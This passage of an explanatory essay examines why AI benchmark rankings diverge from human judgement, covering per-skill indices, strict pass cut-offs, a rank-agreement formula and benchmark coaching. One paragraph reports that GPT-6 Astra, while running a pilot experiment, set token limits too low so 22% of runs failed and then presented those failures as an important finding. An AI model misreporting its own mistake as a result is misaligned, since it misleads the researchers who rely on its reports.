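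Another likely reason is that a single index number averages over different skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by skill for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra then led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and scored a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Someone using the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering. Even two models with the same overall score can be good at quite different things.

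Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) give a third ranking in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology, chosen because the most advanced models should matter most there. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they call it bad at software engineering. So the same model leads on one set of professional tasks, ties on a broad index and is well behind at Epoch. These results can all be correct, because each covers a different set of tasks.

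Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark would easily catch a program that crashed, but recognising this kind of mistake in a fluent report takes someone who knows how such experiments go wrong.

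### The same grades as a tie

The 17-point gap also depends on how Epoch summarises its grades. Hong found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. If Epoch had scored each model by the share of tasks it completed to that standard, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would have tied at zero.

Suppose a task has 20 rubric items and a model meets each one independently. At 82% per item, it would meet all 20 about 2% of the time, and at 65%, almost never. Real items are not independent, because one bad decision tends to spoil several of them, but a model that meets 82% of them can still be far from finishing the task. Hong and colleagues add that the items a model meets may be the easy ones, so meeting 65% of them doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done.

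The choice of tasks can also hide progress. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for a test of what models can't yet do, but it lowers the average score. If Epoch keeps replacing solved tasks with harder ones, scores could stay at 65% for years while models take over more of the work. But if a benchmark never changes, its scores reach the maximum and no longer distinguish the best models.

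The Remote Labor Index uses a strict cut-off, of the kind that would have given Epoch's models a score of zero. Human evaluators compare a model's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and web applications, with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent at the benchmark's release scored 2.5%. The rise comes partly from better software around the models.

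A cut-off like this can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in score. If a client has 20 requirements, a model that meets each one 90% of the time meets all of them in 12% of projects, and a model that meets each one 95% of the time does so in 36%. A benchmark that tested the requirements separately would rank the two models in the same order, but it would put them only five points apart and wouldn't show that the better model is about three times as likely to meet every requirement.

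### When the rankings should agree

Two things mainly determine whether a benchmark and human graders will put a pair of models in the same order. One is how far apart the models are, and the other is how closely success on the benchmark's tasks goes with success on the tasks people grade. Let ρ be the correlation between the two kinds of success across all the models someone might compare, and let d be the gap between two models on the benchmark, in standard deviations. If both kinds of success follow a normal distribution, then

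P(same order) = Φ(ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

| Benchmark gap d | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57% | 52% |
| 1 | 83% | 62% |
| 2 | 97% | 73% |

When the gap between two models is very small, even a good benchmark is hardly better than chance at ranking them. These figures assume that both measures are free of error, so real agreement will usually be somewhat lower.

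In the Self-Instruct results, the Pearson correlation between benchmark scores and the shares of outputs judged acceptable is 0.77 across all six models, but −0.02 without untuned GPT-3. The correlation comes from the wide gap between that model and the other five. Benchmark scores were enough to separate a model that rambles from ones that answer, without human graders, but they did not show how human graders would rank the other five.

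A correlation from a study that includes very weak models will therefore overstate how closely human ratings and benchmark scores agree on the strongest ones. At the end of 2026, the leading models are often only a few index points apart, so their order on the index is weak evidence of which one a particular employer would prefer.

ρ should be high when the benchmark's tasks resemble the intended use and have short answers that a metric can score properly. It should also be high among models that differ mainly in size, as in the Llama study. It will be lower when the graders care about things the benchmark leaves out, as METR's maintainers did when they turned down code that passed its tests.

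ρ can also fall after someone has measured it. Hong and colleagues compare models trained for a benchmark to a student coached for a college entrance exam. Once developers practise on tasks like those in the test, scores rise faster than the ability the test was meant to represent. The SuperNI models are an open and quite innocent case, since Wang and colleagues listed them separately and explained why they did well. A buyer comparing commercial models seldom knows how much each developer has practised, and so can't tell which scores to discount.

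Human graders are most useful for comparing two models with similar benchmark scores or very different training. They should grade outputs from the work the models will do. For a company that wants help with contracts, having its own lawyers grade each model's work on fifty contracts could easily be more informative than another thousand exam questions, although the margin of error on each model's share of acceptable answers would still be about 14 percentage points.
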